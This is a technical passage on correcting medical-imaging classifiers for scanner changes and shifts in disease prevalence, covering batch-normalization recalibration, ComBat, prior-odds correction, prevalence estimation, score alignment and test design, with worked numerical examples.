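Hospitals with more disease need another way to find healthy patients, such as biopsies, blood tests or radiology reports. The network's predictions are less reliable, but they can still be useful when most patients are healthy. In the example with 10% prevalence, nearly all the images the network calls healthy are healthy. Comparing their mean with that of source images called healthy gives an estimated offset of 0.73, much better than the 0.13 from balancing both classes. Repeating the step with the corrected threshold raises the estimate to about 0.96.

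This shortcut fails where healthy patients are rare. If 90% of patients at the cancer centre are ill and its scanner subtracts 1 from every activation, most of the images called healthy show tumours, and the same comparison gives an offset of about +0.47 instead of −1.

Even with perfectly chosen patients, healthy-to-healthy matching depends on diseased tissue responding to the scanner in the same way as healthy tissue. If a hospital takes liver CT scans at a different time after injecting the contrast agent, the brightness of tumours and healthy liver may change by different amounts. If healthy activations rise by 1 and diseased ones do not rise, the correction moves the threshold to 1 while diseased images still average 2, so sensitivity drops from 97.7% to 84%.

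Estimating the gain from healthy tissue is risky in channels that respond almost only to lesions. Healthy activations in the clean lesion channel described earlier had a standard deviation of 0.1. If a grainier scanner doubles that to 0.2 without raising lesion activations, the formula gives a gain of 2 even though only the noise has increased. The effective threshold then rises from 1.51 to 3.03, and the network would miss a faint lesion with an activation of 2.5. In such channels, it may be safer to correct the mean and leave the standard deviation unchanged.

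The two healthy groups also have to be alike. Younger women tend to have denser breasts, which look whiter on a mammogram. If the healthy women at the source were younger and this raised their channel average by 0.5, matching would underestimate the scanner's offset by 0.5. A hospital can reduce this error by comparing women of the same age, provided the developer supplies healthy statistics for each age band. "Healthy" may also mean different things at the two sites. A patient without a tumour at a liver clinic may well have cirrhosis, which such patients in a trauma unit usually don't have.

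### Phantoms, repeat scans and unaffected tissue

Hospitals can compare their scanners without deciding which patients are healthy. They already test scanners with phantoms, manufactured objects whose materials and dimensions are known. If both hospitals scan the same phantom, any difference in brightness, noise or sharpness comes from the machines or their settings. The hospitals can use that difference to correct patients' images before they enter the network.

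A phantom is much less useful for deep layers. A network trained on livers cannot be expected to respond to a plastic cylinder as it does to a liver, and a channel that detects tumour margins may hardly respond at all. Deep-layer activations for the phantom are therefore poor evidence of how the scanner changes those activations for patients.

People scanned at both hospitals, sometimes called travelling subjects, provide a correction for every layer, because their images show real anatomy and the network can process both scans of each person. The average difference between the two scans in a channel estimates the scanner's offset for that channel, and variation between people cancels out. If people differ from each other with a standard deviation of 1, and the difference between one person's two scans varies around the offset with a standard deviation of 0.3, ten travelling subjects would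 give an estimate as precise as two separate groups of about 220 people each.

Bridgeford and colleagues call this a cross-over design and note that it works despite many kinds of confounding, including by unrecorded factors. It still assumes that people don't change between scans. If everyone visits the old scanner in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, the estimated scanner effect will include any effect of the time of day, unless the researchers randomize the scan order or record and adjust for what changed.

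Travelling subjects are usually healthy volunteers, so the result still has to carry over to diseased tissue. Repeat X-rays and CT scans are harder to justify than repeat MRI or ultrasound because they expose the subject to more radiation. Comparison is easier in pathology, where a laboratory can put the same glass slides, including those with tumours, through both scanners. This measures differences between the scanners but not in staining. To include staining, each laboratory would have to prepare neighbouring slices from the same block of tissue.

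Paired scans could also show in which directions, across many channels, the scanner shifts a model's features. Sharma and Tapadiva tried something similar with their blood-cell collections, but without scanning the same cells twice. They removed from each model's features the three directions that best separated the collections, then retrained the classifier. Average macro-F1 on the new instruments rose by 0.063, with no loss on the original one. The gain ranged from 0.145 for one general-purpose model to almost nothing for another.

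The patient's own unaffected tissue is the cheapest reference, because every scan already contains it. Two methods for brain MRI show how this works:

- White-stripe normalization, from the 2014 paper by Shinohara and colleagues, finds the histogram peak for normal-looking white matter and takes a narrow band of intensities around it. It then subtracts the band's mean from the whole scan and divides by the band's standard deviation. A lesion outside the band has little influence on either number.
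- RAVEL adds a second step. It takes voxels of the fluid around the brain, whose intensity should not depend on the disease, and finds patterns of variation that they share across scans. It then uses linear regression to remove those patterns from every other voxel.

Both methods correct the image before it reaches the network. If the scanner changes the image only by a uniform gain and offset, this is enough, and the stored statistics are right for every layer. The correction cannot undo a change in sharpness or noise texture.

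Unaffected tissue can also supply statistics inside the network, if the hospital leaves out every position whose receptive field touches a lesion. A round tumour 200 pixels across covers 12% of a 512 × 512 slice, but with receptive fields 101 pixels wide, it affects about 31% of positions. In the deepest layers, where a receptive field may span the whole image, no unaffected positions remain, so their statistics have to come from whole images of healthy people.

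| Reference | What it can correct | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom | Input intensities | Its materials respond to the scanner as tissue does |
| People scanned at both hospitals | Every layer | Only the scanner changed between visits, and diseased tissue responds as theirs does |
| Unaffected tissue | Input intensities and early layers | The disease leaves this tissue unchanged |

### ComBat with the diagnosis as a covariate

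Researchers who pool measurements from several hospitals often do have a diagnosis for each patient, and ComBat lets them use it. The method came from genetics, where laboratories process samples in batches. For measurement $k$ of person $j$ at site $i$, its model is

$$Y_{ijk}=f_k(X_{ij})+g_{ik}+d_{ik}\,e_{ijk}.$$

Here $X_{ij}$ holds the person's covariates, such as age and diagnosis, and $f_k$ is the value that the model expects for such a person at any site. The site adds an offset $g_{ik}$ and multiplies the remaining individual variation $e_{ijk}$ by $d_{ik}$. After estimating all three parts, ComBat returns

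$$Y^*_{ijk}=\frac{Y_{ijk}-\hat f_k(X_{ij})-\hat g_{ik}}{\hat d_{ik}}+\hat f_k(X_{ij}).$$

The method subtracts the expected value, corrects the remainder, and then adds the expected value back. Including the diagnosis in $X$ preserves the difference between ill and healthy people, which would otherwise become part of $g$ wherever prevalence differs between sites.

ComBat also makes its estimates more stable by pooling them across measurements. *Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA* explains that, in brain imaging, this pooling assumes a site affects different parts of the image in similar ways, for example by raising the mean or the variability throughout.

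In the earlier gain-and-offset model, a scanner that multiplies every activation by 1.2 also stretches the difference between ill and healthy patients, from 4 to 4.8 in the two-group example. ComBat's equation applies the multiplier only to individual variation and assumes that the disease has the same effect at every site, so ComBat would spread the extra 0.8 over its other estimates. Healthy-to-healthy matching accounts for the stretching because it multiplies the distance $\mu_S-h_S$ by the gain.

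### How uneven groups weaken the comparison

Including the diagnosis removes the bias, but it can leave a large amount of uncertainty that later analyses overlook. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, work out how much. Suppose batch $i$ contains $n_{iA}$ people from group A and $n_{iB}$ from group B. Comparing the groups within that batch is as informative as an effective sample size of

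$$\nu_i=\frac{1}{1/n_{iA}+1/n_{iB}},$$

and the batches' values add up to a total of $\nu$. An analyst who corrects the data first and then forgets about the batches will calculate with $\nu_0=1/(1/n_A+1/n_B)$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the overall group sizes.

In one of Nygaard and colleagues' simulations, the split between groups was one to five in one batch and five to one in the other. With 12 people, $\nu$ is 1.67 and $\nu_0$ is 3, and with 1,200 people they rise to 167 and 300. Their ratio stays the same, so the confidence intervals are about a quarter too narrow at either sample size.

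Nygaard and colleagues also reanalyzed a comparison of a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version. The laboratory had measured gene activity on 17 chips, several of which held only one of the main treatments. After ComBat with treatment as a covariate, 2,011 genes appeared to differ between the drugs. When the researchers left the data unadjusted and included the chip in the statistical model instead, only 11 did. Both counts come from the same data, but those data were processed differently from the original study's, so the reanalysis does not show exactly how many of the published findings were wrong.

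*Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction* describes the second analysis as a one-step method because it estimates batch effects and group differences together. Recalibrating a network is necessarily a two-step method, so any error in the hospital's estimate of the scanner's offset enters the stored statistics and affects every later patient's results. More generally, the review *Image harmonization* says that removing an estimated site effect makes the corrected measurements depend on each other, and that the success of harmonization depends on how precisely that effect is estimated.

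Nygaard and colleagues' formula is also useful with the roles reversed. To estimate a difference between scanners, we compare the hospitals within each diagnosis and add up the effective sample sizes. If the source has 5,000 healthy and 5,000 diseased images and the target has 200 healthy images and no diseased ones, the healthy comparison contributes $1/(1/5000+1/200)\approx192$ and the diseased one contributes nothing. The target's lack of diseased images barely reduces the precision, as long as the target's diagnoses are known and the scanner affects both classes alike.

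### When one site has only ill patients and the other only healthy ones

If every source patient is healthy and every target patient is ill, each diagnosis has an effective sample size of zero. Suppose healthy patients average −2 on the source scanner and ill patients average 3 on the new one. The gap of 5 could be a disease effect of 4 plus a scanner offset of 1, or it could be due entirely to disease or entirely to the scanner. Adding diagnosis to ComBat does not help, because the diagnosis and site columns are identical. Data from more such patients would give a more precise estimate of the gap but would not separate the disease effect from the scanner offset.

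*Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* describes a similar design in genetics, with one treatment per processing batch, as extreme but not uncommon. Genes that the treatments do not affect can then appear to differ between treatments, and they may rank above the genes that are affected.

A network's source data normally include both healthy and ill patients, so the difference between them on the old scanner is known. Matching patients can therefore work in principle even at a hospital with only ill patients, if the hospital can find source patients with equally severe disease. The main danger is a training set whose tumour scans come from one hospital and whose healthy scans come from another. The network may then have learned to recognize the scanner instead of the tumour, and no choice of normalization statistics can fix that.

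Partial overlap is more common, and the risk is that software may return an answer anyway. Bridgeford and colleagues' alternative, Matching cComBat, first excludes people who have no counterpart at the other site. If one site scanned adolescents and adults and the other scanned adults and elderly people, the method estimates the site effect from the adults alone. If too few people match, it gives no estimate.

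They applied their methods to brain scans of more than 1,700 people from 27 studies. Where the data were inadequate to determine whether the sites differed, the standard methods still gave confident answers and the new ones did not. Where the data were adequate, the standard methods' results were closer than the new methods' to those from uncorrected data. Nobody knows the true site effects in these studies, so the comparison does not prove which methods were more accurate. For the cancer centre, a result of "not enough overlap" would at least be a reason to scan a few volunteers on both machines before changing the network.

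## Setting and testing the threshold after recalibration

Correct statistics return the decision threshold to its training value, which may still be wrong for the new hospital's patients. In the two-group example at 1% prevalence, the threshold returns to 0, but the best threshold is 1.15. A hospital can make this adjustment at the network's output if it knows or can estimate its prevalence.

### Correcting the odds for a known prevalence

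In label shift, the only part of Bayes' rule that changes is the prior odds, $p/(1-p)$, so the hospital can swap the source's prior odds for its own:

$$\text{corrected odds}=\text{predicted odds}\times\frac{p_T/(1-p_T)}{p_S/(1-p_S)}.$$

Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of patients with and without cancer gives a woman an 80% probability of cancer, or odds of 4 to 1. In a screening programme with 1% prevalence, the prior odds are 1 to 99 rather than 1 to 1, so her corrected odds are 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%. With more than two classes, the hospital multiplies each class's probability by that class's share of its own patients divided by its share of the training data, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

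A rough figure for prevalence is usually good enough, because the threshold depends on its logarithm. If the true prevalence is 0.5% and the programme assumes 1%, the threshold in the two-group example is 1.15 when it should be 1.32. The relative harm of the two kinds of error can matter more. If a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the programme should flag anyone whose corrected odds exceed 1/50, which lowers the threshold from 1.15 to 0.17.

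All of this assumes that the network's predicted odds are right for the source's patients, but plain recalibration distorts those odds. The table shows the two-group example at 1% prevalence, with false positives and false negatives weighted equally.

| Statistics | Prior correction | Effective threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for the scanner | No | 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 23 |
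| Correct for the scanner | Yes | 1.15 | 80% | 99.9% | 3 |
| Plain recalibration | No | −1.96 | almost 100% | 52% | 479 |
| Plain recalibration | Yes | −1.41 | almost 100% | 72% | 274 |

Prior correction divides the odds by 99 in both cases, but after plain recalibration the threshold starts at −1.96 instead of 0 and moves only half as far. The recalibration batch has a standard deviation of 1.08, compared with 2.24 in training, so recalibration roughly doubles the spread of the activations and makes the network's odds far too extreme. The hospital would have to divide the odds by about 170 billion to raise the threshold to 1.15. At the cancer centre, where prevalence is 90%, prior correction after plain recalibration raises sensitivity from 66% to 78%, compared with 99.5% for prior correction with the correct statistics.

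The hospital therefore has to correct the statistics before it corrects the odds, for example by matching healthy patients with healthy patients.

Correcting for uneven classes during training may not be enough either. Park and colleagues trained a network with balanced softmax, which builds a similar correction for class proportions into the training loss. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images with severe label shift, most of the adaptation methods they tested still did worse than the unadapted network. They attribute this mainly to methods that train the network on its own biased predictions, so the result is only indirect evidence about batch-normalization statistics.

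### Estimating an unknown prevalence

A screening programme can look up its cancer rate, but many departments don't know how common a finding is among their patients. The share of images that the network flags is a poor estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. If we know the network's sensitivity and specificity from labeled source images, the flagged share $q$ should be

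$$q=p\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-p)(1-\text{specificity}),$$

and solving for prevalence gives

$$p=\frac{q-(1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

For several classes, the same calculation uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network assigns images of each true class to each predicted class. Black box shift estimation is based on this calculation, and using it lowered scores on blood cells from new instruments.

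With undistorted features, the network in the two-group example flags 3.2% of people when prevalence is 1%, and the formula correctly estimates 1%. After plain recalibration on the same patients, the network flags 48.9%, and the formula estimates 49%. That is close to the training prevalence of 50%, so a prior correction based on it would change almost nothing. The estimate is also wrong when a new scanner is left uncorrected. If the scanner adds 1 to every activation and the network keeps its stored statistics, the formula estimates 23% when the true prevalence is 10%.

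The error rates in the confusion matrix come from source images, so they apply only if the network still responds to each class in the same way. *Fisher Consistency for Prior Probability Shift* makes the general point that a prevalence estimator can be consistent under one kind of dataset shift but not under others. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* warns that label-shift corrections may drastically worsen clinical performance when the images themselves have changed.

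*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Murphy and colleagues, 2023) describes maximum likelihood as an alternative to the confusion matrix. One standard procedure starts with a guess at the prevalence, corrects every patient's probability for it, averages the corrected probabilities to get a new prevalence, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. This uses the full probabilities rather than just counting flags, but it relies on the same assumption as the confusion-matrix method. In the two-group example, it also gives a prevalence of about 49% after plain recalibration.

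Small samples add uncertainty. At 1% prevalence, 200 undistorted images give an estimate with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, too imprecise to distinguish 1% from zero. With a sensitivity and specificity of only 80%, the standard error is 4.8 points. In *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025) describe the two main tasks in estimating prevalence as removing the bias that comes from the training prevalence and quantifying uncertainty. They say it is unclear whether bootstrapping, which repeats the estimate on resampled data, or Bayesian methods quantify uncertainty better.

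A hospital that knows its prevalence can use the first formula as a check. At 1% prevalence, the network should flag about 32 people in 1,000. If it flags 489, something is wrong, but the hospital can't tell from the count alone whether the scanner or the recalibration is the cause.

### Matching the scores to a reference

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, leave the network alone and correct its output scores. Their method, Unsupervised Prediction Alignment (UPA), has three steps:

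1. Run the network on a reference set from the original scanner and an unlabeled alignment set from the new one, and compute the cumulative distribution of each set of scores.
2. Fit a piecewise linear function that maps the new distribution onto the reference distribution. A score that exceeds 97% of the new scores becomes the score that exceeds 97% of the reference scores.
3. Apply this function to every later score from the new scanner, and keep the original cut-off.

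They trained a breast-cancer network and set its cut-off so that sensitivity equalled specificity on a reference set from Hologic scanners. They then applied it to mammograms from three other manufacturers. They used 1,000 cases for alignment and 2,500 others for evaluation, and averaged the results over 500 random draws. A second experiment used patches of pathology slides from two hospitals with unfamiliar staining. The table gives Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1).

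| Target images | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, IMS Giotto (Hungary) | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Mammograms, Siemens (UK) | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| Mammograms, GE Healthcare (UK) | 0.644 | 0.640 |
| Pathology, fourth hospital | 0.868 | 0.864 |
| Pathology, fifth hospital | 0.859 | 0.863 |

The index rose substantially only on the Hungarian scanner. On the others, sensitivity and specificity had moved in opposite directions, and alignment brought them closer together again without changing their sum much. That correction still matters to a hospital that chose its cut-off for a particular balance between the two. As few as 250 mammography cases were enough for alignment.

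UPA never changes the order of the scores, so it cannot help a network that has become worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones. It also assumes that prevalence is roughly the same in the reference and target sets. That was true here, with 2.5% positive images in the mammography reference set, 1.8% to 1.9% in the three target sets, and 50% in every pathology set. In the two-group example, aligning 1.8% prevalence to a 2.5% reference moves the threshold only from 0 to −0.11 and lowers specificity from 97.7% to 97.1%. The change is small because nearly everyone in both sets is healthy, so aligning the scores mostly matches healthy patients with healthy patients.

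Without the reference set, recalibration would have compared the new hospital's images with the enriched training set, which was 22.7% positive. In a channel whose class means are 4 apart, the error in the mean would then be 0.84, compared with 0.03 using the reference set, which is 2.5% positive. A reference set that resembles the new hospital's patients therefore removes much of the confounding.

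When the prevalences differ widely, UPA fails in the same way as recalibration. In the two-group example, with a balanced reference set and a target prevalence of 1%, UPA would make the network flag half of the people screened. Roschewitz and colleagues say that UPA can still work if the hospital knows its prevalence and resamples the reference set to match. In that example, aligning to a reference set resampled to 1% prevalence puts the threshold back at exactly 0 for any scanner that preserves the order of the activations.

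In this one-channel example, alignment to a matched reference would also undo the error from plain recalibration, because recalibration preserves the order of the activations too. In a real network with many layers, recalibration can change that order, so correcting the statistics is safer than relying on alignment. Resampling by diagnosis does not remove differences in severity, such as the larger tumours at the cancer centre.

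If the hospital doesn't know why the scores have changed, Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic alignment without further investigation. In the peer-review file for their paper, *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, one reviewer asked how an automated procedure could avoid correcting the wrong kind of shift. The researchers replied that a hospital should monitor its patient population and could wait a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that staff can look for other causes.

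Roschewitz and colleagues also ran an experiment in which only prevalence changed. The reference, alignment and evaluation patches all came from the same hospitals, so the scores needed no correction for staining. UPA still altered the scores, and the changes grew as the difference in prevalence increased. They present this as evidence that UPA can detect a shift in prevalence. The result also demonstrates the confounding directly, although they did not report how much sensitivity and specificity changed.

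A hospital that can identify some healthy patients can more simply set the cut-off so that the same share of healthy patients score above it as at the source, which is 2.3% in the two-group example. This needs no images of disease and no estimate of prevalence. With 200 healthy mammograms, however, only four or five would lie above the cut-off, so the true specificity would typically differ from the intended 97.7% by about one percentage point.

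### Methods for changing class proportions

In *Test-time Adaptation with Calibration of Medical Image Classification Nets*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2022) train a network to handle unknown class proportions by giving it several final classifiers on top of shared early layers. An adjustment to the training loss, equal to the logarithm of the prior-odds ratio above, makes each classifier learn as if a different stage of disease were twice as common as any other. At the new hospital, the method makes two altered copies of each image, for example by rotating it or adding noise. It then weights the classifiers so that their combined predictions for the two copies agree as closely as possible.

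| Task | Patients tested | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, TENT | Accuracy, Ma and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver fibrosis on CT, centre A | 99 | 52.5% | 53.2% | 61.0% |
| Liver fibrosis on CT, centre B | 50 | 40.7% | 42.7% | 50.7% |
| COVID-19 severity on CT | 370 | 36.2% | 36.4% | 40.2% |

TENT, the method close to recalibration, made little difference here. The gain at centre B was only five patients. To check that class proportions caused the ordinary network's losses, Ma and colleagues resampled the training set in steps towards the proportions at centre A. Performance at centre A improved as the proportions came closer.

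Some of the gain must have come from training and combining several classifiers, rather than from better thresholds. At centre A, the method also raised the average area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) from 77.7% to 82.3%. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, and multiplying everyone's odds by the same number cannot change it. The method assumes that each disease stage looks the same at every hospital, so it does not correct for a new scanner.

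Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence that prevalence needs separate attention, in *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment*. Across 30 medical classification tasks, they found that ignoring a change in prevalence can severely harm the accuracy of predicted probabilities, the choice of decision threshold and the assessment of performance. They also found that prevalence can be estimated accurately and reliably from the data. Their workflow estimates the new hospital's prevalence and uses it to adjust the trained classifier, without new labels.

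Those findings cover changes in prevalence but not changes in scanner. A hospital that has recalibrated could follow the workflow only after confirming that its network still scores ill and healthy patients as it did at the source.

### A test with labeled images

A developer with labeled images from both scanners can extend the test proposed earlier for lesion burden to cover prevalence and the scanner. The test patients again stay the same while the recalibration batch changes, and every version of the network keeps the original cut-off. The batches have prevalences of, say, 0%, 1%, 10%, 50% and 90%. At each prevalence above zero, one batch contains small lesions and another contains large ones. Each combination needs several random draws so that chance differences between batches are not mistaken for an effect of case mix.

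Ideally, the test should use images of the same patients from both scanners, which is easiest to arrange in pathology. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* treats a new scanner model as a major change that calls for comprehensive revalidation, and suggests running a subset of slides through both the old and new systems and comparing the algorithm's final outputs. That comparison would miss the effect of case mix if the laboratory recalibrated on only one batch, so the test also has to vary the recalibration batch.

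In the two-group example, with a new scanner that adds 1 to every activation, the test would give these results (sensitivity first, then specificity):

| Recalibration batch | Test patients on old scanner | Same patients on new scanner |
|---|---|---|
| None (stored statistics) | 97.7%, 97.7% | 99.9%, 84% |
| 1% diseased | 100%, 52% | 100%, 52% |
| 50% diseased | 97.7%, 97.7% | 97.7%, 97.7% |
| 90% diseased | 66%, 100% | 66%, 100% |

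Each batch comes from the same scanner as the test images. The first row measures the harm from the scanner, and the changes down each column measure the harm from case mix. If the two columns still differ after recalibration on batches with the same patients, the scanner's effect is more than a uniform gain and offset. Repeating the grid with prior correction, healthy-patient matching or another remedy would show how much each reduces the harm.

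Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the proportion of test patients who are ill, so the test set can be half ill and half healthy to estimate both precisely. With 200 healthy patients, a specificity near 98% has a standard error of about one percentage point. Comparisons between batches are more precise because the developer can count the patients whose results changed.

The developer should then convert the rates into the number of alarms at a realistic prevalence. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, did this for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which few patients under surveillance develop cancer. Their test collection had 23,176 images without visible early cancer and 3,232 with it. In each of 1,000 random draws, they kept all the negative images and sampled enough positive ones to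 give 100 negatives for every positive. For most of the 11 teams' networks, only a small share of the alarms were correct, even though several networks separated positive from negative images well.

One of Jaspers and colleagues' main measures is the share of alarms that are correct at the cut-off that finds 90% of cancers. This is useful for comparing networks, but it would not reveal the fault that recalibration causes, because the cut-off is set afresh using the test labels. A network whose threshold had moved to −1.96 would score as well as before. A hospital without labels keeps its old cut-off, so the test must use the old cut-off too.

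For segmentation, the test set also needs scans with no lesions. Dice can't distinguish small errors from large ones on these scans, because the true region is empty. The score is 0 whether the model marks a single false voxel or a false tumour the size of a fist, and 0/0 if it correctly marks nothing. In the earlier segmentation example, recalibration on lesion-free images quadrupled the number of falsely marked pixels per image, but Dice would be 0 in both cases. The developer should instead report the volume of falsely marked tissue, in millilitres, and the number of separate false lesions in each lesion-free scan.

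### How AUC hides a shifted threshold

Many studies report AUC as their main result because it does not depend on a cut-off, but for the same reason it does not show when a threshold has moved. In the two-group example, recalibrating separately on two batches of equal size, one with 10% prevalence and the other with 90%, does not change the order of the patients within each batch. The AUC is therefore 0.998 in both, exactly as with the stored statistics. At the fixed cut-off, however, specificity falls to 66% in the low-prevalence batch and sensitivity falls to 66% in the high-prevalence batch.

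Pooling the two batches lowers the AUC to 0.77, because recalibration lowered the scores in the batch where most patients are ill and raised them in the batch where most are healthy. If we pair every diseased patient in the pool with every healthy one, 81% of the pairs consist of a diseased patient from the 90% batch and a healthy patient from the 10% batch. The diseased patient has the higher score in only 71% of those pairs. With stored statistics and no change of scanner, the pooled AUC would have stayed at 0.998.

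A high pooled AUC does not prove that the network is sound. Suppose a weaker network separates the group means by one standard deviation, which gives an AUC of 0.76 at each hospital. If the scanner at the hospital with 90% prevalence adds 1 to every activation, the pooled AUC with stored statistics rises to 0.89, because the offset raises scores at the hospital where most patients are ill. Reports should therefore give the AUC for each hospital as well as the pooled AUC, along with the sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off that the hospital will use.
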